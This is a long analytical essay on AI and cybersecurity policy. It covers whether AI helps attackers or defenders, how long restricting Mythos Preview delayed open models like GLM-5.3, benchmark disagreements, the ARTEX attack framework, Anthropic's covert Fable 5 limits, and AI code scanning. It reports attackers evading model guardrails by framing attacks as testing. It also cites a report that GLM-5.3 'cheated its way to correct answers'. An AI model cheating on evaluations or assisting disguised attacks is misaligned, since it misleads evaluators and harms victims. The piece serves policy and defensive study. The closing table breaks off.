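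Saxe also claims that attackers were not short of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. He reasons that if a shortage had been holding them back, models that find such flaws would have caused a surge in break-ins by June, and nobody had seen one. He made a similar point in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* in April, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Most attackers, he wrote, get what they want through deceptive messages, stolen passwords and flaws that are already public. He added that every fraudster could already use cheap chatbots and synthetic voices, but the predicted wave of scams had not arrived.

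One of Saxe's readers disagreed with him about the flood. Fraud losses recorded by the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. These figures don't isolate AI's share, and the rise began before good chatbots existed, so they don't refute Saxe, but they make it harder to say that nothing much happened.

Saxe grants that many intrusions go unseen, but argues that intruders can't accomplish much inside a network without sometimes being noticed, so a surge in unseen intrusions would also raise the number noticed. This holds only if defenders keep noticing about the same share. If they notice one in ten of 1,000 intrusions, they notice 100. If AI then doubles the intrusions to 2,000 and halves the share they notice, they still notice 100.

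The timing is a bigger problem for his argument. Anthropic's restrictions had kept its strongest models from most attackers, so the absence of a surge is equally consistent with the restrictions working and with his view that attackers didn't need such models.

### AI as extra labour

According to Saxe, what defenders lack most is people. Security teams receive far more warnings than they can investigate, so they deal with the obvious ones and the rest pile up. He hopes that every human engineer might eventually direct a hundred AI agents that find and fix bugs, spot badly configured machines and, in time, make repairs on their own. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) also expects defenders to gain more than attackers, because AI is good at detection and poor at deception.

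But attackers are short of labour too, and Saxe's argument seems weakest here. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that building a sophisticated exploit takes expertise and a lot of manual work, so attackers either concentrate on a few valuable targets or use automated tools against thousands. Agents running in parallel can make attacks profitable at a much larger scale, so the paper proposes giving defenders hacking agents as well. Saxe could therefore be right that attackers have all the flaws they need, and still underestimate what they would do with more labour.

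More labour brings attackers diminishing returns. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* gives the example of a gang that uses AI to send more scam emails to an organisation's employees. The gang will already have picked the easiest people to research and deceive, so each additional target is harder to find. This is a reason to expect harm to grow more slowly than the attackers' capacity, though it could still grow a lot.

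In *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Chris Rohlf, whom Saxe credits with convincing him of the argument's basic shape, expected language models to help defenders significantly more than attackers, but noted that even the best defences do nothing if nobody adopts them. Saxe was more pessimistic in March than in his June essay. He published a post that month titled "Dual-use AI security tools advantage attackers", on the grounds that the best AI tools were for finding flaws while defensive tools lagged behind. The two positions are compatible if wide access lets defensive tools catch up, but then the benefit to defenders is a forecast about what people will build.

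### Who builds the defences

That forecast rests on Saxe's claim that the best way to get good defensive tools is to give the strongest models to as many different defenders as possible, including junior engineers, hobbyists and graduate students. A model can't protect a network until somebody builds it into a reliable system. An earlier generation of students and professors did much of the foundational work on fuzzing, which means feeding a program unusual inputs until it breaks.

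In *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, bulutmf points out that an attacker can use a raw model opportunistically, while a defender must first connect it to real sensors, company policies and live machines. After that, defenders have the advantage, because they control the network and know what normally happens on it. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also forecasts opportunities for attackers in the short term and an advantage for defenders in the long term. If that order is right, it supports restricting access briefly to give defenders a head start, then making the models widely available.

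The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, says in *The AI Security Landscape* that agents which find zero-days benefit society when responsible defenders control them. Saxe would presumably agree, but he wants far more defenders to have access than the early programmes admitted. OpenAI's broader vetting partly addresses this. Anthropic's tier for exploit development admits only organisations, so a student who wants to build a better testing tool cannot get in.

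Wide access to strong models doesn't guarantee wide benefits. A commenter on *The dual use gap*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, suggested asking who receives the defensive help, since small organisations, local governments and volunteer maintainers may lack the expertise to use it. Saxe has described regional hospital networks whose entire security staff is one or two IT workers. A model file would not help them much. They need someone to sell or give them a finished product, which is an argument for letting many companies build such products.

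Hugging Face, which has a stake in the popularity of open models, made a related case in April. Its *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) divides defensive work into finding a flaw, verifying it, coordinating a response and distributing the patch. A community can share this work on open software, while a closed product depends on one vendor. Keeping code secret also protects it less than it used to, because AI can help attackers work out what a compiled program does. The company recommends that organisations run open tools and agents on their own machines, specify in advance what the agents may do, and require human approval for some steps. Staff can then inspect what an agent did and why.

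Much of this supports open code and open tools, which don't require the strongest models to have open weights. Hugging Face also argued that Mythos owed its results to the whole system around it, including computing power and specialised software, and that smaller models in well-built systems might do as well. If that were true, withholding Mythos would do little to hinder or protect defenders. But in the UK AI Security Institute's December results, newer OpenAI models succeeded where an older one had failed, which suggests that the model matters a great deal. The case for running models privately is stronger, and Hugging Face's experience supports it. That summer, the company had to analyse a break-in with an open model because closed models refused.

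### The lessons of encryption and Metasploit

Saxe thinks history has shown that dual-use tools benefit defenders. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and controlled its export, because criminals and foreign states could use it to hide their messages. The government eventually relaxed the controls, and the same technology now protects online banking. Saxe says people raised similar fears about fuzzing, about Kali Linux (a free operating system full of hacking tools) and about Metasploit, a public toolkit of ready-made exploits. Each time, he writes, the argument that these tools help defenders won because it was correct. He offers no data for this, and winning a policy argument doesn't show that a side was right about the harm.

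The encryption story fits one part of the present dispute. Rules restrain law-abiding people most, since a bank or hospital needs tools it can legally use and a criminal does not. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the policy institute CEPA, argues that restricting AI will at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders at a disadvantage. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier similarly asked the US government to make clear that it would not ban models with sophisticated cyber abilities, so that defenders would not have to turn to Chinese ones.

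But encryption mainly protects data. Ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files, but only after finding some other way in, which a model that writes exploits provides. Rohlf more carefully compares encryption to AI-enabled defences. He thinks these defences could make common cybercrime harder while skilled attackers adapt, much as encryption made surveillance harder without ending it.

Metasploit is a closer match, because testers use it to prove that a flaw matters and criminals use it to break in. In the October 2025 essay *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier adds the example of IDA Pro, a program that let many more people do the laborious work of taking software apart. AI could spread the skill of finding flaws in the same way. But Schneier also warns that AI threatens to tip the balance completely towards attackers, because an agent is useful if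 it excels at just one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication.

Metasploit is more limited than such an agent. Its exploits mostly target known flaws, so organisations can block most of them by keeping their software up to date. It also needs a person to choose the method and decide what to do next. A model that can find a new flaw, exploit it and move through the network does the work of both the toolkit and its operator. The number of attacks then depends less on how many people have the skill and more on how much computing attackers can afford.

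### What attackers have done since June

ARTEX, an open-source tool that a developer published in July 2026 for authorised security testing, is a modern test of the comparison. It has no model of its own, so users connect it to an outside one. They describe a goal in ordinary language, and its agents carry out the steps. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals and other attackers have used it since at least August, and that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers used it to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

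The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*), but copies kept spreading. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, about nine in ten of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

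Each side can find support in the ARTEX attacks. The attackers mostly used cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, which the FBI attributes partly to the lack of observable guardrails when users described the work as testing. Withholding Mythos would not have stopped them. Todd stresses in *FBI ARTEX Alert* that many of them also got in through access that organisations had already granted, which fits Saxe's claim that attackers have little need for unknown flaws. On the other hand, the FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. It eases the labour bottleneck, though people still choose the targets and supervise. The FBI has given no count of incidents that would show how much harm ARTEX added.

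Other evidence since June is mixed. In November the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth said that attackers have been exploiting a flaw for an average of seven days by the time a company learns of it and issues a patch. *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once* (Thompson, 2026), which carries her interview, attributes that month's run of technology failures mostly to rushed repairs. According to *Tech outages are “gentle” compared to what could come* (Backus, 2026), the US intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, told Congress that maintenance and technical changes had caused the outages, not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. The failures are therefore poor evidence of a wave of attacks, but they suggest that finding flaws faster does some harm even when the finders mean well.

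In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, an interview recorded after the release of GLM-5.3, Saxe said that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers, and he still thought that releasing Mythos and GPT-5.6 faster would have been better on balance. But he had become more worried about the future, and thought cybercrime could get much worse within a few years. Coding agents have made software engineers perhaps three times as productive, and they might do the same for criminals. He suggested planning as if three outcomes were equally likely: nothing changes, things get somewhat worse, or attackers acquire large numbers of agents.

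Social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) remains the hardest part to judge. A reader asked Saxe whether his evidence covered it, and he later told ChinaTalk that it was the leading way into networks. He thought AI had added little damage there so far, because people already clicked on badly written messages. He may be overlooking newer methods. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes Jasper Sleet, a group whose members use AI to invent identities, disguise their faces in video interviews and hold three or four remote jobs at once. Limits on writing exploits would not prevent these schemes, which rely on abilities that ordinary customers also want.

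### Who has to prove their case?

Saxe accepts that locking down a model may one day make sense, and says he will say so if the evidence supports it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, also wants evidence to decide. It proposes that governments permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. The evidence for the risk must also reach a minimum level of confidence, so an estimate based on guesswork would not justify a restriction, however large the harm it predicts.

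Less burdensome measures include any that stop harm at a later stage, such as banks blocking suspicious payments, security companies repairing flaws, and suppliers controlling dangerous materials. The commentary also accepts more oversight than many supporters of openness would volunteer, in the form of outside evaluation before release, made a legal requirement if necessary. Government institutes would receive the results, and the developer would explain its decision in writing.

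It doesn't say how much confidence is enough. The comparison of mistakes that can justify a delay can also set this threshold. Let q be the probability, given the evidence, that a model is dangerous. Let W be the cost of wrongly restricting a harmless model, and R the harm from wrongly releasing a dangerous one that a restriction would have prevented. Restriction is then the better bet when

q × R > (1 − q) × W, or equivalently q > W / (W + R)

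If the two mistakes cost the same, restricting a model is justified once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 50%. If wrongly releasing a model costs $9 billion and wrongly restricting one costs $1 billion, that threshold falls to 10%. Always requiring strong evidence for a restriction therefore means assuming that mistaken restrictions do a lot of harm or that mistaken releases do little. The second assumption was easier to defend in August 2025, when the commentary could describe the advantages that the best models gave bad actors as negligible. That description is no longer plausible for cybersecurity.

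People also disagree about what should count as evidence. According to Saxe, the government held back Mythos and GPT-5.6 because tests showed that their abilities exceeded a threshold. He would have looked at how attackers and defenders were actually using AI, and he wants a new organisation to track this. Records of actual use are better evidence of harm than laboratory tests, but they arrive later. For open weights, which nobody can recall, they arrive too late to stop the release. Permission by default is therefore hardest to defend for open-weight models, which are the ones AI Frontiers wrote about. Its proposal for outside evaluation before release helps, but it leaves open what to do when the results are ambiguous, and permission by default would then let the release go ahead.

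If a release goes wrong, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in it, such as the patients of a hacked hospital. AI Frontiers objects to laws that would make developers liable for other people's misuse, because a developer of open models can't control what users do. That objection is fair, but without liability or some kind of insurance, the victims bear the loss. A mistaken restriction also hurts outsiders, but less visibly, because nobody can count the break-ins that a defender would have prevented with a model they never received. Officials who are blamed only for visible disasters will therefore tend to restrict too much, which is perhaps the best reason for putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

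### Who gets to decide?

Even a restriction that improves security gives somebody the power to decide who may use the technology. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, made this argument well before Mythos. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that anyone with a full model has far more power than people who use it through a limited service, and that this gap would itself become dangerous if AI became powerful enough to justify the restrictions.

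The events of June 2026 made this worry concrete. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, argues that restricted releases, heavy safeguards and export controls are concentrating control of AI in a few companies and US agencies. Officials can use such controls for safety or to punish a company that displeases them. The restrictions followed a public clash over military use of Claude, so people had reason to suspect they were punitive. Foreign customers also learned that Washington could cut them off without warning. Stimson also criticizes the administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget while officials focused on access. It concedes that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right because it was the first model of its kind.

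Anthropic gave critics their best example when it released Fable 5. Willison (2026) pointed to a passage in the model's 319-page safety document, which said Anthropic had decided to limit Fable's help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models. Users could see when the cybersecurity filters had diverted a request, but they couldn't see when these limits applied. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer, for instance by altering the request or adjusting the model's internal workings. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it set the limits because recent models could speed up their own development, and it didn't want to help the developers most willing to break its terms.

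Researchers were furious, including some who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that safety had been hype to justify monopoly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Howard's objection that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried. Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research team, accepted the limits on hacking and biological weapons but compared the limits on AI research to Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools. In a later letter, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, he argued that a meaningful part of AI safety work now aims to frighten people into accepting rules that protect established companies.

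Anthropic apologised within two days and made the limits visible. It explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests. This engineering trade-off is real, but customers who may be getting deliberately weakened answers can't trust any answer on the subject. The limits stayed, and flagged requests now go openly to Claude Opus 4.8. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the limits entirely.

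The episode is much stronger evidence against Anthropic's limit on AI research than against restrictions in general. A filter on exploits protects third parties from the user, but a limit on AI research also protects Anthropic from its competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose matters more to the company. Shevlane suggests that outside bodies could write the rules, which would address the complaint about Anthropic but not Stimson's complaint about Washington.

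Open weights would reduce this dependence without ending it. AI Frontiers admits that perhaps only a few rich companies will be able to train the best models, and that those companies may eventually stop sharing them. Many of the strongest open models of 2026 came from Chinese developers, so a user who wanted to avoid relying on Anthropic or the White House might instead rely on Z.AI or Moonshot to keep releasing models. But the user would still have any copies they had already downloaded, and nobody could switch those off the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June.

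## How long does a restriction keep a capability out of other hands?

The best-documented restriction of 2026 kept the ability to write working browser exploits from the public for between four and five months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to chosen organisations. On 28 August Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, which wrote such exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. The delay was much shorter for finding flaws, and is probably longer for carrying out a whole attack on a network.

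Rival developers needed far less time than the public. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since the institute began testing. Mythos Preview was still clearly better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. But if OpenAI had offered GPT-5.5 without safeguards, Anthropic's caution with Mythos Preview would have achieved much less.

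### Turning test scores into months

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model on CAISI's own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Measured by release dates, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general ability and four months behind in cyber ability.

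CAISI combines the results of many tests into one score per model, using a statistical method called item response theory. The method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, which lets testers compare models that took different sets of tasks. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. The simplest formula with that property is

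odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 1. With 400 more points, its odds are 10 to 1, or about 91%. To find how far an open model lags behind closed ones, testers plot the scores of the best closed models against their release dates. They then count the months between the date a closed model first reached the open model's score and the open model's release. If the best closed models gain 100 points a month and the open model's score is uncertain by 100 points either way, a measured lag of four months could really be anywhere from three to five.

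The choice of tests can change how long the lag appears to be. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on that test and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, a much wider gap than on a popular public set of programming problems, where they scored 75.3% and 87.1%. Developers can train on public problems, deliberately or not, so public tests may make a lag look shorter than it is.

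Britain's AISI also got two different estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trails closed models. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, it matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks to test on, and because a model may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

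These figures describe past lags. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, but AISI said this did not guarantee that an open model would match Mythos Preview four months after April. Evidence from July even suggested that none would. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's new model finished the attack in The Last Ones in one of its ten runs, but reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Yet a naive projection from the June figure would have worked well. It would have added four months to 7 April to get 7 August, and Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 a week after that date.

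### The 143 days

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed the weights by two weeks for safety checks. Z.AI released the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). That was 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, including the 14 days of Z.AI's own delay.

Anthropic withheld the whole model for only the first 63 of these 143 days, when the public could not use anything of its class from Anthropic. For the remaining 80 days, anyone could use Claude Fable 5, with filters on its cyber abilities. If those filters had been ready in April, a general release with them might have protected the public nearly as well. Restricting first the model and then its abilities can therefore have gained at most 143 days compared with releasing it unfiltered.

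Anthropic had expected this to take 6 to 12 months, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 22 May 2026), but GLM-5.3 took just over three months. By late September, Fasano and others at Anthropic were writing that such models "have now arrived".

A Lawfare commentary calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to prepare for everyone being able to run a model like Mythos 5 at home. The dates support at least the direction of that forecast, but they don't show that the restriction was pointless, since Anthropic had claimed only that it would give defenders some time.

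### Why the tests disagree

Whether GLM-5.3 really caught up with Mythos Preview depends on the part of an attack that a test measures.

| Test | What the model must do | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (run by Z.AI) | Reproduce known flaws | 84.5% | Fable 5: 83.8%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (run by Z.AI) | Turn a known browser flaw into an exploit, with credit for partial success | 54.4% | Fable 5: 78.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 76.5% |
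| ExploitGym (run by Z.AI) | Run unauthorised code on a target within two hours | 105 of 869 tasks | Fable 5: 181; GPT-5.6 Sol: 216 |
| Browser exploits (run by Anthropic) | Produce a complete working exploit | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Multi-stage attacks (run by Irregular) | Plan and carry out an attack across a simulated network | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |

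Z.AI's figures come from its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026). The lag has disappeared on CyberGym, but the test may no longer separate strong models well. GLM-5.2 scored 77.2% and the best closed models about 84%, even though they differ enormously in what they can do with a flaw after finding it.

ExploitBench starts from that later point. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, together with the patch that repairs the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. There are 41 flaws, and for each one the software checks 16 possible achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. As Cheng and colleagues explain, showing that a flaw exists doesn't mean anyone can do harm with it. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July, and far below the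 score of Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. So GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the best model of April, but the best closed models had improved further by then.

Anthropic's own test is the most direct comparison, although Anthropic competes with Z.AI. It is also the most relevant of the five tests, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview largely for its skill at writing exploits. In 410 attempts each, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit 12% of the time and Mythos Preview 14%. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about two percentage points, so the results don't show which model is better at this task.

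The government's estimate is similar. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Irregular's scenarios suggest a longer lag. Each requires the model to choose a route into a network, complete steps that depend on one another, and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, more than any other open-weight model Irregular had tested. Pogorelec (2026) adds in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That would put GLM-5.3 about eight months behind. But this estimate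 is rough because it relies on the first sign of the ability in closed models. GPT-6 Astra faced different scenarios, so its score isn't directly comparable with GLM-5.3's.

Results also depend on how testers count attempts. A model that succeeds in 14% of single attempts would succeed at least once in about 60% of tasks if it had six independent tries at each. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, pooled over six trials. GLM-5.3 did so on seven when Japan's AI Safety Institute gave it one attempt per flaw. The difference in attempts could explain much of this threefold gap.

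The Japanese tests also show that the wrong test settings can make a capable model look nearly harmless. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, less than GLM-5.2's 2.80. The testers found in the logs that the model had submitted nothing for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that affected how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34, above the 5.22 of Claude Opus 4.8. The institute's assessment also lagged behind the release of new models. On 2 October it reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent, but it based this on GLM-5.2, and the weights of GLM-5.3 had already been public for five weeks.

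Memorisation complicates all the tests that use published flaws. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which can reveal what was changed. Closed models do this too, so memorisation probably inflates scores for both open and closed models, and it could make the lag between them look either longer or shorter.

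### Could small models already do it?

Soon after the April announcement, Aisle, a security firm that sells AI tools for finding flaws, claimed that small public models had reproduced many of the findings Anthropic had published. Aisle came close to arguing that existing public models could do what Mythos Preview did. If that were true, the restriction kept the capability from no one.

Aisle gave the models only the relevant code, which made the task much easier than searching a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. A small model flags the flawed function 90% of the time, but it also flags 5% of the sound ones. It will look impressive if it is tested only on the flawed function, yet running it over the whole program will produce about 500 false alarms and probably one real one. These invented figures exaggerate the problem for a company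 with good tools for checking alarms, but Aisle's test did not include searching a whole program and separating real flaws from false alarms.

Aisle's result does support the narrower claim that a good system around a modest model can find many of the same flaws. The firm later claimed that its own agents were already outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That fits the CyberGym scores, where the strongest models have only a small advantage. Models differ more at writing exploits. Cheng and colleagues found that every model they compared could trigger the flaws in ExploitBench, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape V8's protective sandbox. So restricting Mythos Preview probably did a good deal to keep exploit-writing scarce for a few months, but had little effect on who could find flaws.

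### What could make the delay longer

The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Having fewer chips slows training, so a job that takes three weeks on 20,000 chips would take twelve weeks on 5,000, all else being equal. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked both the most advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model.

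GLM-5.3 makes it harder to rely on this. It was announced two months after GLM-5.2 and scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. Both models use the same base model, and Z.AI attributes the whole improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a finished base model to perform tasks well. Post-training also takes computing power. *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (杨, 2026) mentions dozens of times more practice environments for long tasks and a very long training period. More chips would presumably have allowed Z.AI to finish sooner.

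Nobody has measured how many months the chip controls add. AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026 while the controls were in force. The lag might have been even shorter without them, but the drop suggests that chip controls alone won't maintain the lag for years.

The cost of running a model is another possible barrier. KIberblick says GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, but attackers can rent hardware or use a hosting company. The Japanese institute estimated that running all 41 ExploitBench tasks cost $679, or about $17 each. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a more realistic exercise, in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000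 each. Such prices wouldn't deter a ransomware gang, though they might deter a bored teenager.

Open models also tend to be cheaper than the closed ones they match. AISI estimates that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Running costs therefore add little to the delay for organised attackers, although they limit how many attacks someone can run at once.

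Blocking distillation would also lengthen the delay if imitation is what keeps it short. Tests by the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.AI had built GLM-5.2 partly by distilling American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But it's hard to see how distillation from Claude could explain GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits. Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations, and Fable 5 passed flagged security questions to Opus 4.8, which scores lower than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 may have learned general problem-solving from American models and the rest from practice, as Axios reports that Z.AI trained it on cyber tasks in controlled environments. This training is slightly at odds with the model card, which describes the cyber capability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected.

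### What could make it shorter

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the capability immediately, and if he posts the file, everyone else can get it too. A stolen login is less serious because the developer can close the account. Both risks grow with the number of people who have legitimate access. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, it helped more defenders but also created more accounts that could be stolen.

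Slower American releases also shorten the measured lag. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January, and a Chinese company publishes an equally strong one in July. If the American model is released in January, the measured lag is six months. If the company holds it back until April, the measured lag is three months, although nobody in China worked any faster. CAISI and AISI count from release dates, so this effect could account for some of the narrowing since 2025.

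Defenders lose time even if the narrowing is only apparent. If a company finishes a model in January but, out of caution, waits until April to give it to vetted defenders, they lose three months of a possible six-month head start. Early access avoids this loss, which is a good argument for vetted access over keeping a finished model entirely in-house.

### What China allows

The public lag ends only when someone decides to publish. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the length of an American head start depends partly on Chinese policy.

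That policy has favoured openness. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promotes open-source AI, and a year later the authorities let Z.AI publish GLM-5.3, a model that the company itself considered unusually good at attacking software. Z.AI presented the two-week delay as its own decision. According to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence requires organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before offering the model to others as a hosted service. Everyone else may run the model, modify it and sell services based on it without a review, so the condition affects only a few giant cloud companies.

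Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters in October that China's AI industry needed stronger checks and more safety testing, and that he expected its leading laboratories, which he called tightly governed, to make corrections. If the Chinese government told developers to keep their best models closed, criminals and small companies around the world might wait much longer for the next openly released model. The government itself would not have to wait, since it could use the models before anyone published them. A longer delay before public release would therefore do more to protect hospitals from ransomware gangs than to protect government ministries from Chinese intelligence.

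## Can scanning software for flaws do the work of restricting models?

Scanning can provide part of the protection that restricting models does, and for software with a well-staffed repair team it may provide most of it. An installed repair also keeps protecting users after a restriction ends. But AI has made flaws much faster to find than to repair. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic's models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic knew of repairs for 629. Much of that software depends on maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after a project's code and decide what goes into it.

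### How an AI system scans code

A scan starts with choosing where to look. The test in *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 past flaws in 188 projects, and the median codebase has more than 1,100 files and 387,000 lines. Anthropic's tools for security teams map a program, pick out the parts an attacker would probably target, and send several copies of the model to search them.

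The model then reads the code and guesses at a mistake. In one CyberGym run, the researchers had described the flaw to the model in advance, whereas a model looking for new flaws has to come up with the suspicion itself. The flaw was in a program that reads image files and mishandled one block of data if the block was too short. The model found the relevant function, studied a sample image from the program's own test files, and built a new image with a short block. That image didn't crash the program, but a second version with one more byte did.

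Testers can check a model's suspicion of a flaw by building the program with a sanitizer and running it. A sanitizer is a set of checks that stops the program with an error report as soon as it misuses memory. That report is stronger evidence than the model's reading of the code, which can easily be wrong. But sanitizers mostly catch memory errors. They wouldn't detect a website showing one customer another customer's bills, so someone has to judge such cases in another way.

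The findings then need sorting, because two crashes may have the same cause, a developer may already have fixed the problem, or an attacker may have no way to trigger it. Anthropic or a security firm it works with reproduces each finding, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report. The maintainer receives the report privately, with a deadline after which the finder may publish.

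The repair is often small. The median fix in CyberGym changed seven lines in one file. But the maintainer has to test it, and Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Users then have to install the new version. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use and 107 days for the rest. Moody’s based these figures on data from February 2026, so they may have changed since.

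AI has greatly sped up the steps up to the crash. The best models solved under 20% of CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Models can also draft reports and repairs, but people still do most of the checking, approving and installing. In April, *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source projects, predicted that the bottleneck would keep moving to the next step.

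### From 759 crashes to an installed repair

The CyberGym study shows that many crashes can yield few new flaws. While trying to reproduce old flaws, the models also caused 759 crashes in versions of the programs where developers had already fixed those flaws. Wang and colleagues ran the same inputs on the latest versions, and 35 still caused a crash. After working out the causes by hand and removing duplicates, they had nine new flaws, which had been in the software for at least 969 days on average.

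The example below makes two assumptions to estimate how fixes for the nine flaws would reach users' machines. The first is that maintainers patch the nine at the same rate as the new flaws in the whole study, where they had patched 10 of 34 when the paper was written. The second is that installation takes 107 days, the Moody's median.

| Stage | Number left | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
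| Crashes in repaired versions | 759 | Measured |
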